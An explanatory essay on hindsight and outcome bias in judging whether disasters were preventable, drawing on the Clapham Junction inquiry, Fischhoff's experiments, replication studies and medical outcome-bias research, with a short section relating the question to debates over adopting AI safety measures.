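# Hindsight bias in judging whether disasters were preventable

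## What the claim "this disaster was preventable" contains

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to judge it more foreseeable or more inevitable than it seemed beforehand, or to misremember their own forecasts. It is a particular worry after disasters because the investigators, courts and journalists who decide whether a disaster was preventable work backwards from the outcome. Anthony Hidden, the barrister who led the public inquiry into a train crash in south London, wrote in *Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident* (1989) that almost any human action or decision can come to "look more flawed and less sensible in the misleading light of hindsight". He added that critics must keep themselves constantly aware of this.

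The remark comes near the end of the report, at the start of the chapter on who was responsible. A list of named railway employees and what each of them did wrong follows it. Hidden had heard 122 witnesses over 56 days, and he thought he would be abdicating his duty if he kept his criticisms to himself. He could consistently believe that hindsight makes decisions look worse than they were and that some of these decisions were bad anyway. To tell bad decisions from ones that only look bad in hindsight, we have to be clear about what it means to say a disaster was preventable.

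### Four claims in one sentence

The charge usually takes the form "a known precaution was ignored". A known precaution, here, is a protective measure that somebody had identified and that the decision-makers could have used before the disaster. The sentence sounds like a single claim, but it contains at least four:

1. The people who made the decision knew about the hazard.
2. A remedy was available to them, and it would have worked.
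3. They could have told this warning apart, at the time, from the other warnings they were getting.
4. The remedy was worth its cost, judged on what they then knew.

The claims about hazard and remedy can be true of a disaster even when the claims about warning and cost are false. In an invented example, a company runs thirty ferries. Its engineers know that a worn gearbox can seize and leave a ship without power, and that removing and rebuilding the gearbox for £40,000 would prevent this. Each ship has a vibration alarm. Across the fleet, the alarms go off about 300 times a year, nearly always because of weed or driftwood on a propeller. A worn gearbox sets off an identical alarm, and about once in ten years the cause is a gearbox about to seize. On one of these occasions the gearbox seizes, the ferry drifts onto rocks in a gale, and five people die.

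The investigator finds an alarm in the log from eleven days before the wreck. The company knew that gearboxes seize and how to prevent it, but it saved £40,000 by not rebuilding this one. On the day of the alarm, nobody could have distinguished it from the other 3,000 or so that decade, so the real choice was whether to rebuild a gearbox after every alarm. This general policy, acting on every warning that looked as serious as the one that proved right, would have cost £120 million. If the ship and the five lives are valued at £30 million, the policy costs four times what it saves. Afterwards, the company seems to have risked £30 million to save £40,000, but it could not have chosen to rebuild only the gearbox that was going to fail.

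Suppose the hazard, the remedy and the wreck are the same as before, but a £100 oil sample shows metal filings when a gearbox is failing and nothing when the trouble is weed. Sampling after every alarm would cost about £300,000 over the ten years, plus the cost of an occasional rebuild. If the company knew about the test and didn't bother to use it, it has very little defence.

### Clapham Junction, one precaution at a time

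On the morning of 12 December 1988, a crowded commuter train ran into the back of a stationary one near Clapham Junction and then hit a third train coming the other way. Thirty-five people died and nearly 500 were injured. The driver of the crowded train had passed every signal in his favour, because the one behind the stationary train had failed to turn red. Two weeks earlier, a technician working on the signal wiring had left an old wire connected at one end and bare at the other. The day before the crash, unrelated work on neighbouring equipment disturbed the wire and it made contact, which let current reach the signal by a route that bypassed the train detection.

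The precaution at issue was an independent wire count, in which someone other than the installer counts the wires on the altered equipment. It meets the four claims about as well as one could ask of a known precaution. In November 1985, a wiring fault near Oxted, south of London, let a signal show green when it shouldn't have, and one of the errors was two wires on a terminal meant for one. British Rail's internal inquiry concluded that a wire count would have caught it. In February 1986, a manager wrote to the construction engineers at all four depots in the region, called the lessons fundamental, and told them that full wire counts must be made. A formal instruction repeated the requirement in May 1987.

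The count applied to every new installation, so nobody needed to pick out one warning among many. British Rail had in effect judged the counts worth their cost when it made them compulsory, and Hidden found that the tester on the day had the time, facilities and help to do one. He concluded that the accident would not have happened if British Rail had properly taught the lessons of Oxted.

Even so, the claim that "the people who made the decision knew" needs qualifying. Geoffrey Bailey, who ran testing for the whole region from 1986 to 1988, admitted to a "blind spot" about wire counts. He left them out of the checklists he drafted for the new instruction. His superior added them but never raised the omission with him. Bailey also believed that the instruction was not yet in force, and the engineer who tested this project until October 1988 had never read it. British Rail therefore had the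 knowledge in its files and among some of its managers, but several of the people responsible for testing did not have it. Whether that counts as knowing depends on whether one is judging the organisation or the individual, and Hidden judged both.

Managers also had other risks to watch. *Watching the weak signals*, by the confidential railway safety-reporting service CIRAS, takes up Hidden's suggestion that British Rail had become almost blind to faults of this sort while it concentrated on drivers passing red signals. CIRAS thinks British Rail was probably right to give red signals most of its attention, though not all of it. That priority would be a decent defence for missing a faint warning, but it is a poor one for leaving out a check that the rules already required.

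By contrast, no type of automatic train protection then in use, which stops a train if the driver passes a red signal, would have prevented the crash. Anyone looking for an ignored precaution would have found it quickly, because the chief railway inspector had called for it in his annual report for 1985, railways on the Continent were using it, and British Rail had not fitted it. But every type took its information from the existing signals, so it would have copied the fault and let the train through. Only a system wholly independent of the signalling could have prevented the crash. Hidden was satisfied that no such system was feasible at the time, and that nobody could have expected British Rail to have one.

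The cost of train protection was in dispute as well. British Rail put the version it preferred at £140 million and the savings from avoided accidents, very roughly, at £6–10 million a year. The project fell short of the 7% return that the Department of Transport required. Hidden thought the sums were poor, because they borrowed the official value of a road death and did not count the benefits over the equipment's whole life. So it remains open whether train protection was worth buying in 1988, and the answer has no bearing on this crash. (Radios in drivers' cabs fall somewhere in between. Hidden could not exclude that they would have prevented the accident, and could not say whether the chance was a good one.)

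"Preventable" means little until somebody names the precaution. For example, a wire count would have prevented Clapham, but the train protection of the day would not have.

### Adoption failures and knowledge gaps

An adoption failure is a disaster that happened because people did not use a known precaution, whereas a knowledge gap is one that happened because they did not yet understand the hazard or its remedy. Clapham was an adoption failure. The wreck of the invented ferry was too, though it fits the term a little awkwardly, since the company knew how to rebuild a gearbox and didn't do it. Calling a disaster an adoption failure describes its cause and does not by itself blame anyone. It is fair to say that people "ignored" a warning only if the warning was also recognisable and the remedy was worth its cost. It is easy to show that there was an adoption failure and then assume that blame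 is deserved.

The boundary with knowledge gaps is not always sharp either. *Post-Incident Retrospective Process Assessment*, a US National Academies chapter on investigating chemical accidents, distinguishes safety analysts who never imagined a chain of events from those who underestimated its probability. Failing to imagine it is a knowledge gap, but underestimation is harder to classify. Hindsight may make the accident look more likely than it was, but the original estimate may also have been too low because analysts assumed that the safety equipment would not fail and that staff would carry out the emergency procedures properly. An investigator who corrects only for hindsight could excuse an estimate that was too optimistic when it was made.

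Knowledge can also fade. In August 2017 a train collided with another at low speed outside London Waterloo, after signalling work in which somebody had failed to reverse a temporary wiring change. The project team had decided to secure the points (the movable rails that set a train's route) in the correct position, but nobody did so. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), in *Report 19/2018* (2018), noted similarities with Clapham and feared that some of Hidden's lessons "may be fading" from the industry's collective memory. On the record this was an adoption failure, though to an engineer who had never heard of Clapham it might have felt much more like a knowledge gap.

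### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Outcome bias, which is closely related to hindsight bias, means judging the quality of a decision by its result, even when the result reveals nothing about what the decision-maker knew. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, illustrate the difference with a patient who dies after a risky operation. An observer shows hindsight bias by exaggerating afterwards how foreseeable the death was, and outcome bias by thinking less of the surgeon's decision because the patient died. An observer who shows outcome bias may still accept the odds as they stood before the operation.

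The two biases therefore distort different parts of the charge. In the ferry case, someone with hindsight bias reads the log and feels that this alarm must have stood out, which inflates the claims about what the company knew and what it could have recognised. Someone with outcome bias may accept that the alarm was one of 3,000 identical ones but, because five people died, still feel that the company chose badly. This affects the judgment of whether the remedy was worth its cost.

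Reasoning from outcomes is sometimes justified. According to Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. They observe that governments do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. A result can also justify changing the odds one assumes next time, so the ferry company ought to reconsider how often its gearboxes fail. Baron and Hershey call the judgment biased only when the judge already has all the relevant information the decision-maker had and the outcome still changes the verdict. The outcome should therefore count for less as an inquiry goes on. The deaths at Clapham were a good reason on the first morning to suspect that somebody had blundered, but they could add very little about who had once the inquiry had thirteen thousand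 pages of documents.

Baron and Hershey also thought that an outcome could affect the verdict both directly and through hindsight bias, where the death makes death seem more likely in retrospect and so makes the decision look worse. Blank and colleagues looked for this indirect effect by surveying 282 people in Britain and Germany shortly after the 2012 Olympics. They asked how well the Games had gone, how foreseeable that had been, and how good the decision to award them to London was. Perceived success and foreseeability were each associated with a better opinion of the decision, success more strongly, but there was no sign that success affected that opinion through foreseeability. The study was correlational and concerned a happy event, so we can't infer from it how large either effect is after a train crash. It gives some reason to doubt that correcting one bias would correct the other.

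### Why the label matters for AI

People who worry about artificial intelligence disagree over whether the danger comes mainly from unsolved technical problems or from an unwillingness to use measures that already exist. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes two corresponding ways to make AI safer, improving safety techniques and raising the "safety budget", meaning how much usefulness a developer will give up for safety. *A layman friendly summary of alignment research* puts the reliability of current methods for making AI behave as intended far below the standards of civil aviation or nuclear power. Researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, have argued that existing methods could, at least under ideal circumstances, be adequate for early human-level systems without any deep breakthrough. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, cited in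 Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, thinks safe AI is possible but that companies won't deliver it without regulation. People cite past disasters in this argument as evidence about willingness. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) says the hazards behind catastrophes such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger were "well-known beforehand but not acted upon". *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) compares AI companies to the organisations behind Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX, but concedes that the full evidence for the pattern it describes exists only after the failure. If all four claims hold for those disasters, they are good evidence that capable institutions leave worthwhile precautions unused, and better techniques alone may not help much. If some of the disasters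 happened because of gaps in knowledge, they are an argument for research. If some were like the ferry, the decision-makers lacked a way to tell the real warning from the false alarms.

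## How knowing the outcome changes what seems foreseeable

Whether a disaster counts as an adoption failure or a knowledge gap depends partly on what people could have foreseen. Psychologists have tried since the 1970s to measure how much hindsight bias distorts judgments of foreseeability. In their usual experiment, people in the foresight condition judge how likely an event is without knowing what happened, and people in the hindsight condition make the same judgment after learning the outcome.

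Baruch Fischhoff devised the method for his doctoral dissertation at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Historians had already complained that events look inevitable once they have happened, and Fischhoff recalls in *Judgment and Decision Making* that a book about the surprise attack on Pearl Harbor influenced him strongly. But people may learn something from knowing an outcome, so he needed tasks that would separate such learning from bias.

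### The Gurkha experiments

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), Fischhoff described three experiments. In the first, students read about 150 words on a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The passage contains reasons to expect either side to win. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and the terrain suited their raids. The British had trouble finding them, and their officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". The students estimated the probability of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement and a stalemate without one.

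Fischhoff randomly divided the students into five groups. The foresight group read only the passage. Each of the four hindsight groups read the same passage plus a sentence saying that one of the four outcomes had really happened. The British won, so three of these groups were given a false outcome. This was useful because nobody could have raised their estimate of a Gurkha victory by half-remembering the history.

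Students in the foresight group put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while students who had read that the British won put it at 57.2%. Fischhoff also used passages about a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy patients, and he ran two of the four passages twice with different students. In all 24 resulting comparisons, people who had read that an outcome happened gave it a higher average probability than the foresight group did, by a mean of 10.8 percentage points.

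He also expressed the change in terms of odds. A probability of 33.8% is odds of about 0.51 to 1, and 57.2% is about 1.34 to 1, so news of a British victory multiplied the odds by 2.6. Over the 24 comparisons the multiplier averaged just under 2, and it tended to be larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely. Only about 2% of the hindsight students gave the reported outcome a probability of 100%.

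Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. Hebrew-speaking students who weren't told the outcome rated the relevance of the officers' "sharp reverses" at 4.28 on a seven-point scale. Those who had read that the British won rated it at 5.78, presumably because they saw the reverses as the lessons that won the war. Those who had read that the Gurkhas won rated it at 4.11. Accident investigators make similar judgments when they pick out the log entries that mattered.

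People who judge an outcome more likely after learning that it happened are not necessarily making a mistake. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, give the example of an urn that holds red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Four draws, with each ball put back, produce two of each colour, so the chance of blue on the next draw is 50%. The fifth ball is blue, which raises the chance of drawing blue again above 50% (to 4/7, or about 57%, if every mixture was equally likely to begin with). The only mistake would be to claim to have thought 57% before the fifth draw. Similarly, a student who reads that the Gurkhas won may have learned something about mountain warfare.

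Fischhoff's next experiment dealt with this. He gave 80 students the passages with outcomes attached and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. If they could do it, their estimates should have matched those of the foresight groups. Instead they put the reported outcome 9.2 points higher on average, which was not significantly less than the 10.8 points for people who were free to use the outcome. (He ran no new foresight group and borrowed the ones from the first experiment, so some of the gap could be a difference between classes of students.)

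The last of the three experiments comes closest to what an inquiry does. Fischhoff asked 94 students to guess the estimates of other students who had not known the outcome. Guessers who knew an outcome themselves gave guesses for it that were 8.7 points higher than those of guessers who did not. He concluded that people guessed how they would have answered themselves and assumed that everyone else was like them.

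The table gives the average estimates for the Gurkha passage, in per cent, first without and then with the outcome.

| Outcome reported | Judging freely | Trying to ignore the outcome | Guessing other students' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8 → 57.2 | 29.4 → 29.8 | 26.4 → 39.4 |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3 → 38.4 | 23.5 → 21.7 | 24.5 → 42.6 |
| Stalemate, no settlement | 32.3 → 48.0 | 34.7 → 31.9 | 29.5 → 26.6 |
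| Stalemate with settlement | 12.3 → 27.0 | 12.4 → 21.2 | 19.5 → 26.2 |
| Mean rise over all passages (points) | 10.8 | 9.2 | 8.7 |

In the middle column, students who tried to ignore the outcome of the Gurkha passage mostly succeeded. Their estimates rose by about one point on average, and for two of the outcomes they fell. People usually illustrate the bias with this passage, which is a bit awkward because the effect in that experiment came from the other passages. Fischhoff could see no reason for the difference except sampling error, and with 15 to 20 students in each group, he may well have been right.

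### Nixon's trips

Writers often mistakenly credit the Gurkha study to Fischhoff and Beyth, as the entry *Hindsight bias* does on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the forum LessWrong. Fischhoff and Beyth's paper is about how well people remember their own predictions and does not mention the Gurkhas.

In February 1972, just before President Nixon went to China, students in Israel estimated the probability of fifteen possible outcomes of the trip, such as Nixon meeting Chairman Mao at least once. They did the same for his visit to the Soviet Union that May. Between two weeks and several months after the trips, the researchers unexpectedly asked the students to recall their estimates or, if they had forgotten them, to give the estimates they would have made at the time. The students then marked which of the events they believed had happened.

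About three-quarters of participants tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they thought had happened. The proportion was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months, though with groups this small the difference is only borderline significant. The effect was much weaker for events they thought had not happened. Only 57% tended to remember giving these events lower probabilities than they had, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

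Fischhoff and Beyth thought the practical harm was that people forget how often events have surprised them. Students believed that 10% of the events they had given no chance had happened. But of the events they remembered rating below 30%, they believed very few had happened. Someone who gave an event a 30% chance and remembers giving it 50% may decide to prepare better for events with a 50% chance. They will then be unprepared again when an event they rate at 30% happens.

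### Three kinds of hindsight bias, and what might cause them

The two papers measured different things. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* (Groß and Bayen, 2021) divides hindsight bias into three components that can occur separately. The first is memory distortion, as in the Nixon study, where people recall their forecast as closer to the outcome than it was. The second is an exaggerated sense of inevitability, the feeling that the event was likely or bound to happen, which the Gurkha students' probabilities are usually taken to measure. The third is an exaggerated sense of foreseeability, the belief that one saw the event coming.

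Hindsight bias can distort memory, make a disaster seem more foreseeable than it was, or make it seem inevitable, and it matters which of these happens. Memory distortion affects witnesses, including honest ones who are sure they were worried at the time. A false sense of foreseeability directly affects judgments about whether the decision-makers knew. The effect of a sense of inevitability is less straightforward, because someone can believe that a run-down railway was bound to have a crash eventually and also that nobody could have known at which signal or on which morning.

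Fischhoff explained his results by arguing that people immediately fit an outcome into what they already know. A reader who learns that the British won looks for reasons, finds the setbacks that taught the officers caution, and comes to see the British army as one that was improving. The reader then struggles to imagine the war going the other way, or to notice that their view of the facts has changed.

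He considered two alternatives to his own account. People might work backwards from the outcome and so overlook other ways events could have gone, as someone solving a maze from the finish misses the wrong turnings. Or they might start by treating the outcome as 100% likely and then lower that estimate too little. He preferred his own account because it also explains why people are unaware of the effect.

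Groß and Bayen cite experiments in which outcomes seemed more inevitable when people had a meaningful explanation for them. How foreseeable an outcome feels afterward seems to depend more on surprise. People who remember being surprised are less inclined to claim that they knew all along.

Motives may also make an outcome seem more or less foreseeable. In research that Groß and Bayen review, people who had failed to secure an attractive deal came to see the failure as more inevitable, which perhaps made it easier to bear. But people who lost money on a fictitious, risky share purchase rated the loss as less foreseeable afterwards than before. Factory workers who were laid off showed less hindsight bias about the layoffs than colleagues who kept their jobs. If seeing an outcome as unforeseeable protects people from self-blame, the managers responsible for an accident would probably find it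 less foreseeable than the public does, and neither group's judgment would be neutral.

However, the evidence that motives influence these judgments is patchy. Researchers have mainly used hypothetical scenarios to look for links between the judgments and people's feelings, with mixed results. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, thought the main cause was probably cognitive.

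### How strong the effect is

Christensen-Szalanski and Willham combined 122 studies and found an average effect of r = 0.17, which they described as small. They estimated that the bias might change nobody's decision, or at most the decisions of 7–27% of people, depending on how familiar the task was and what people learned about the outcome. They also found that "almanac" questions, which test general knowledge, can produce unusually large effects. In one example of a factual question, from an overview by Blank, Musch and Pohl, people who learned that the story of Aladdin came from Persia, not China, remembered having been more confident of this than they had been. Results from such questions may not apply well to judgments about accidents.

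*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.39, where d is the difference between the two conditions divided by the spread of people's answers. The 1991 figure would be about 0.35 on that scale, so the two reviews agree better than they seem to. If the answers follow a bell curve, d = 0.39 means that a randomly chosen person from the hindsight condition gives a higher estimate than one from the foresight condition about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the outcome made no difference. The true average may be somewhat lower, because journals tend to prefer positive results and only 12 of the 95 studies were unpublished.

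Attempts to repeat the experiment in which students tried to ignore the outcome have given conflicting results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated it very closely with 890 participants and found d = 0.60. FORRT, an open-science organisation with an online atlas of replications, records this result in *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. Chen and colleagues also repeated an experiment in which people who have heard the result of a scientific study judge how likely it is to come out the same way again. They found d = 0.40 with 608 participants, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

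*Hindsight Bias* (Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo, 2025) reports a preregistered run of the ignore-the-outcome experiment with 431 Brazilians, which found no significant difference between hindsight and foresight. Pooling all the comparisons gave d = 0.12. The abstract gives a confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.37, which is probably a misprint because its centre is so far from 0.12, so it is hard to say whether they found a small effect or none. Chance alone does not explain the gap between 0.12 and 0.60 very well. If the researchers split their participants evenly over five groups, as in Fischhoff's first experiment, a simple comparison of two groups would detect an effect of 0.60 nearly every time, and one of 0.39 about three times in four. The wording, the translation or the participants may have affected the result.

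FORRT lists a second failed replication, by Pinto (2024), but it probably uses the same sample as the study by Seda and colleagues. The sentence FORRT quotes from Pinto is nearly identical to one in the Seda abstract, and both studies added the same extension on symptoms of depression. Neither record confirms that they share a sample, but it is safer to count one large successful replication and one failed replication about half its size.

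On balance, the effect looks real, modest and rather variable. If hindsight doubles the odds, as it did on average for Fischhoff's readers, a risk that people would have put at 10% beforehand would look like 18% afterwards. In the invented ferry fleet, where one alarm in 3,000 meant that a gearbox was about to seize, the chance would look like one in 1,500, which nobody would call an obvious warning. A bias of this size therefore cannot fully explain why someone is convinced that a disaster was plain to see.

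There is a catch, which is that the outcomes in Fischhoff's passages had foresight probabilities of between 6% and 44%, and the less likely ones moved more. The doubling may not hold for events as rare as most disasters. (Studies of blame and negligence ask people to judge conduct as well as probability, and their results need not be the same size.)

### When the bias shrinks or reverses

Groß and Bayen measured all three components in the same people and found that they did not all follow the same pattern. The participants, 46 adults with an average age of 22 and 45 with an average age of 73, listened to 16 everyday scenarios, such as a dentist's appointment or baking a birthday cake, and imagined themselves in each. Before hearing the ending, they rated how foreseeable it was, how inevitable the circumstances made it, and how well they expected things to turn out. Ten to fifteen minutes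 later, they heard the scenario again with a good or bad ending, repeated the foreseeability and inevitability ratings, and tried to recall what they had expected.

As expected from the Nixon study, people's memories shifted towards the ending, by 7.2 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and the shift was larger among the older adults. But after learning what happened, people rated it 12.6 points less foreseeable and 8.5 points less inevitable than they had before. The drop in foreseeability was greater for bad endings.

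Groß and Bayen think perceived inevitability most likely fell because the scenarios gave no causes for their endings, so people had trouble explaining them. The participants had also been optimistic, with an average expectation of 69 out of 100, so a bad ending would often have surprised them. The study had no scenarios without endings for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the change came from answering the same questions twice.

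On the day it happens, a disaster is somewhat like one of those scenarios, because it is bad, few people expected it, and nobody can yet explain it. An inquiry later provides an explanation. If explanations make events seem inevitable, an accident should seem more inevitable after a good report than on the morning after the crash, even though nobody can judge the accident properly without the report. This reasoning extrapolates from cake-baking to disasters.

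Scientists' views of their own results provide another test. Many researchers now preregister their studies, committing to a plan, and often to predictions, before they see the data. One argument for the practice is that it keeps them from thinking afterwards that they had expected whatever they found. For *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?* (2026), Blank, Kieslich and colleagues asked 351 people presenting posters at conferences how expected their results seemed. Their answers were unrelated to whether they had preregistered (r = −0.01). Blank, Kieslich and colleagues conclude, in a passage quoted in Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, that researchers seem to have overestimated how general the bias is.

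This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The project's web page, *Preregistration and hindsight bias*, describes preregistration as "unrelated to hindsight bias", but the correlation concerns how expected the results seemed afterwards, and hindsight bias is the difference between how expected they seemed before and after. Researchers who preregister may have had firmer and more accurate expectations to start with, which could mask a protective effect. Still, if the bias were as strong and universal as people often assume, one might have expected some sign of it among 351 scientists.

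### A by-product of learning

Some psychologists think the memory component of hindsight bias is a side effect of updating beliefs, which is useful. Suppose someone guesses that a country has 8 million people, then learns that several similar countries have much larger populations than they had thought. They sensibly raise their estimate for such countries. If they are later asked for their original guess and cannot remember it, they reconstruct it from what they now believe and arrive at, say, 11 million. If the true figure is 17 million, their memory has moved towards the right answer even though nobody told them what it was.

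In *Hindsight bias in the absence of outcome knowledge*, Kreis, Pachur and Groß (2021) asked 292 people to estimate the populations of countries. Recalled estimates shifted towards the truth after people received directly or indirectly relevant information, but not after irrelevant information or none.

According to the abstract of *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025), a 2023 study by Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur found that learning the values of other objects in the same domain was enough to produce hindsight bias. Participants also became better at estimating objects they had not seen before. This improvement is the main reason for calling the bias a by-product, since the same learning distorts the old estimate and improves new ones. The 2025 paper set out to test the result again with a different design.

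If this is right, the ferry company's engineers would learn more about gearboxes from the wreck. That knowledge would help them judge the next alarm, but it would also make them less reliable witnesses to how the last one had looked. Their new opinion would be rational, but it would be irrational for them to believe they had held it all along.

This account is about memory, so it does not obviously explain why people who never made a forecast feel that an event was inevitable. What people learn from an outcome may also be wrong. Most of the students in Fischhoff's hindsight groups adjusted their views to an outcome that had never happened. People may also learn very little about the next accident from a single one, whereas a set of country populations gives them a good deal of information about other countries.

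In his retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff also accepts that events can change what people know. He says the bias arises when people fail to realise how much an event has changed their view of the world, and so underestimate how much they had to learn. He concludes that later researchers have found it in a wide variety of experiments and real settings, and that it makes people unduly harsh on themselves and others. He also concludes that warning people about it has no discernible effect, although helping them reconstruct their earlier perspective might do some good. If that is right, Hidden's advice to stay constantly aware of hindsight would not have been enough to protect the critics at Clapham from the bias.

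## How a bad outcome changes judgments of decisions and precautions

The experiments on the Gurkha war and Nixon's trips measured how likely people thought events had been. After a disaster, people also judge whether somebody made a bad decision, and the outcome can sway that judgment even when they agree about the odds. To test for this outcome bias, psychologists describe a risky decision, state the odds and vary only the outcome.

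### The same operation, with and without a death

Baron and Hershey ran five experiments of this kind. In the first, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One decision concerned a 55-year-old man who had stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the doctor's decision to operate 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. They knew about the 8% risk in both cases, so they could learn nothing from the death about whether the doctor had been right to operate.

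Across seven such pairs of cases, success raised the students' ratings by 0.70 of a point. The true effect may well be larger, because every student rated both versions and many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. The researchers later asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but the outcome had affected their ratings. Four of the eight wrongly believed they had ignored it.

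Students might still have suspected that the doctor knew something they didn't. Baron and Hershey therefore turned to gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where the person choosing can't know more than the students do. In one case, a man chose an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated this choice at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200 instead, they rated his choice lower if they read that he would have won the gamble.

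In the last experiment, students trusted a partner who had been lucky more than one who had reasoned better. The 111 students imagined a partner who drew cards for both of them, with $20 each for a red card. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown share of red cards. In one version, the partner drew first from the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red one. Switching makes sense after a loss, since a black card is some evidence that the unknown deck has few red cards, but it makes less sense after a win. Yet when the partner won both times, 13 students became more willing to let the partner choose for them again and one became less willing. When the partner lost both times, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

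Baron and Hershey suggest that people overextend the sensible rule that bad results usually come from bad decisions. They also found some evidence that a death draws attention to the arguments against operating, though this did not explain the whole effect. A few students seemed to see luck as a personal quality. One wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

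Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass scenario online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. The doctor's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure (d = 1.10). When the patient had made the decision himself, the scores were 1.76 and 0.90 (d = 0.77). Both effects are much larger than the average of 0.39 for hindsight bias, but the comparison is a little unfair because the study compared a good outcome with a bad one. Nobody rated the decision without an ending, so we can't tell how far the failure lowered opinions and how far the success raised them. Even after a failure, the average scores were above zero, which means people still leaned towards calling the decision correct.

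Only 44 participants said that the outcome should not, or probably should not, affect their rating. They showed the bias too, with scores of 1.71 after success and 0.96 after failure. Most of the others thought the outcome should count, which is nearly the reverse of what Baron and Hershey's students had said. Some may have thought the question was about the possible outcomes a doctor should weigh before deciding. But if they meant what they said, many people who judge by results are applying a principle they believe in, and telling them that they judged by results won't change their minds.

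Specialists also judge cases from their own field more harshly when the outcome is worse. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 1991), 112 practising anaesthetists reviewed 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had harmed a patient. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, identical except that a temporary injury became permanent or vice versa. Reviewers rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge, without knowing what the study was about. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury was changed to a temporary one. The effect was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

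Part of this shift might be defensible. A case summary leaves things out, and a reviewer could reasonably take a permanent injury as a hint that the anaesthetist had been slower or clumsier than the summary suggested. That defence doesn't apply to Baron and Hershey's roulette wheel, where chance determined the outcome. Still, 30 points is a large shift to base on a hint, and the same reasoning leads reviewers to judge an anaesthetist more favourably when the patient happens to recover.

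### Three hospital incidents

A reviewer can think a decision was bad without thinking that a different one would have prevented the harm. Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, asked about both. They wrote three fictional hospital incidents based on real ones: a fall, a problem with an X-ray and a wrong dose. Each came with the findings of an investigation. Each incident had three versions with the same events and contributing factors, in which the patient came to little or no harm, suffered severe harm, or died. The 212 participants, recruited through Twitter, each read all three incidents, each with a different outcome. They were 100 members of the public, 71 healthcare staff and 41 people with expertise in patient safety.

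The first three rows of the table give average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. The last three give the share of each group who chose at least one of the two punitive recommendations in a list of eight.

| | Little or no harm | Severe harm | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility of the staff | 2.99 | 3.16 | 3.25 |
| Avoidability of the incident | 4.02 | 3.98 | 3.98 |
| Importance of investigating | 4.09 | 4.48 | 4.73 |
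| Punitive choice, public | 25% | 27% | 34% |
| Punitive choice, healthcare staff | 13% | 13% | 25% |
| Punitive choice, safety experts | 15% | 12% | 24% |

People rated staff only about a quarter of a point more responsible when the patient died. Those who had been the victim of an incident, or had a close relative who had been, rated staff half a point more responsible than others did, so personal history mattered more than the outcome. The increase in punitive recommendations is more striking, from 5% of all recommendations chosen after little or no harm to 8% after a death, though they remained a small minority. The outcome did not significantly change an overall score for how far the recommendations targeted individuals instead of the hospital's systems.

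Lea and colleagues conclude that expertise reduces outcome bias without removing it. Their figures show something a bit different. Experts held staff less responsible than the public did on average over the three outcomes, which is a difference in general attitude. It doesn't follow that a death swayed them less. The share of experts who chose something punitive rose by about 10 points between the mildest outcome and the worst, compared with 9 points for the public. (With 41 experts, this means that six people became ten, so nobody should lean on it heavily in either direction.)

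Participants rated the incidents as highly avoidable whether the patient was fine or died, and the ratings hardly differed. Hindsight bias would explain this quite well. Every participant knew that the nurse or doctor had made the mistake and that it had reached the patient. If this knowledge is what makes an incident look avoidable, ratings should be high whatever happened to the patient afterwards.

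We would expect the same result if the incidents really were avoidable. The participants had just read an investigator's account of what went wrong, and errors such as wrong doses often can be prevented. To tell the two explanations apart, Lea and colleagues would have needed a foresight group to read about the ward up to the moment before the error, then judge how likely the error was and whether the staff could be expected to prevent it. If that group had also expected the incident, a rating of 4 would be fair. The researchers mention hindsight bias as a possible explanation but say they did not test for it.

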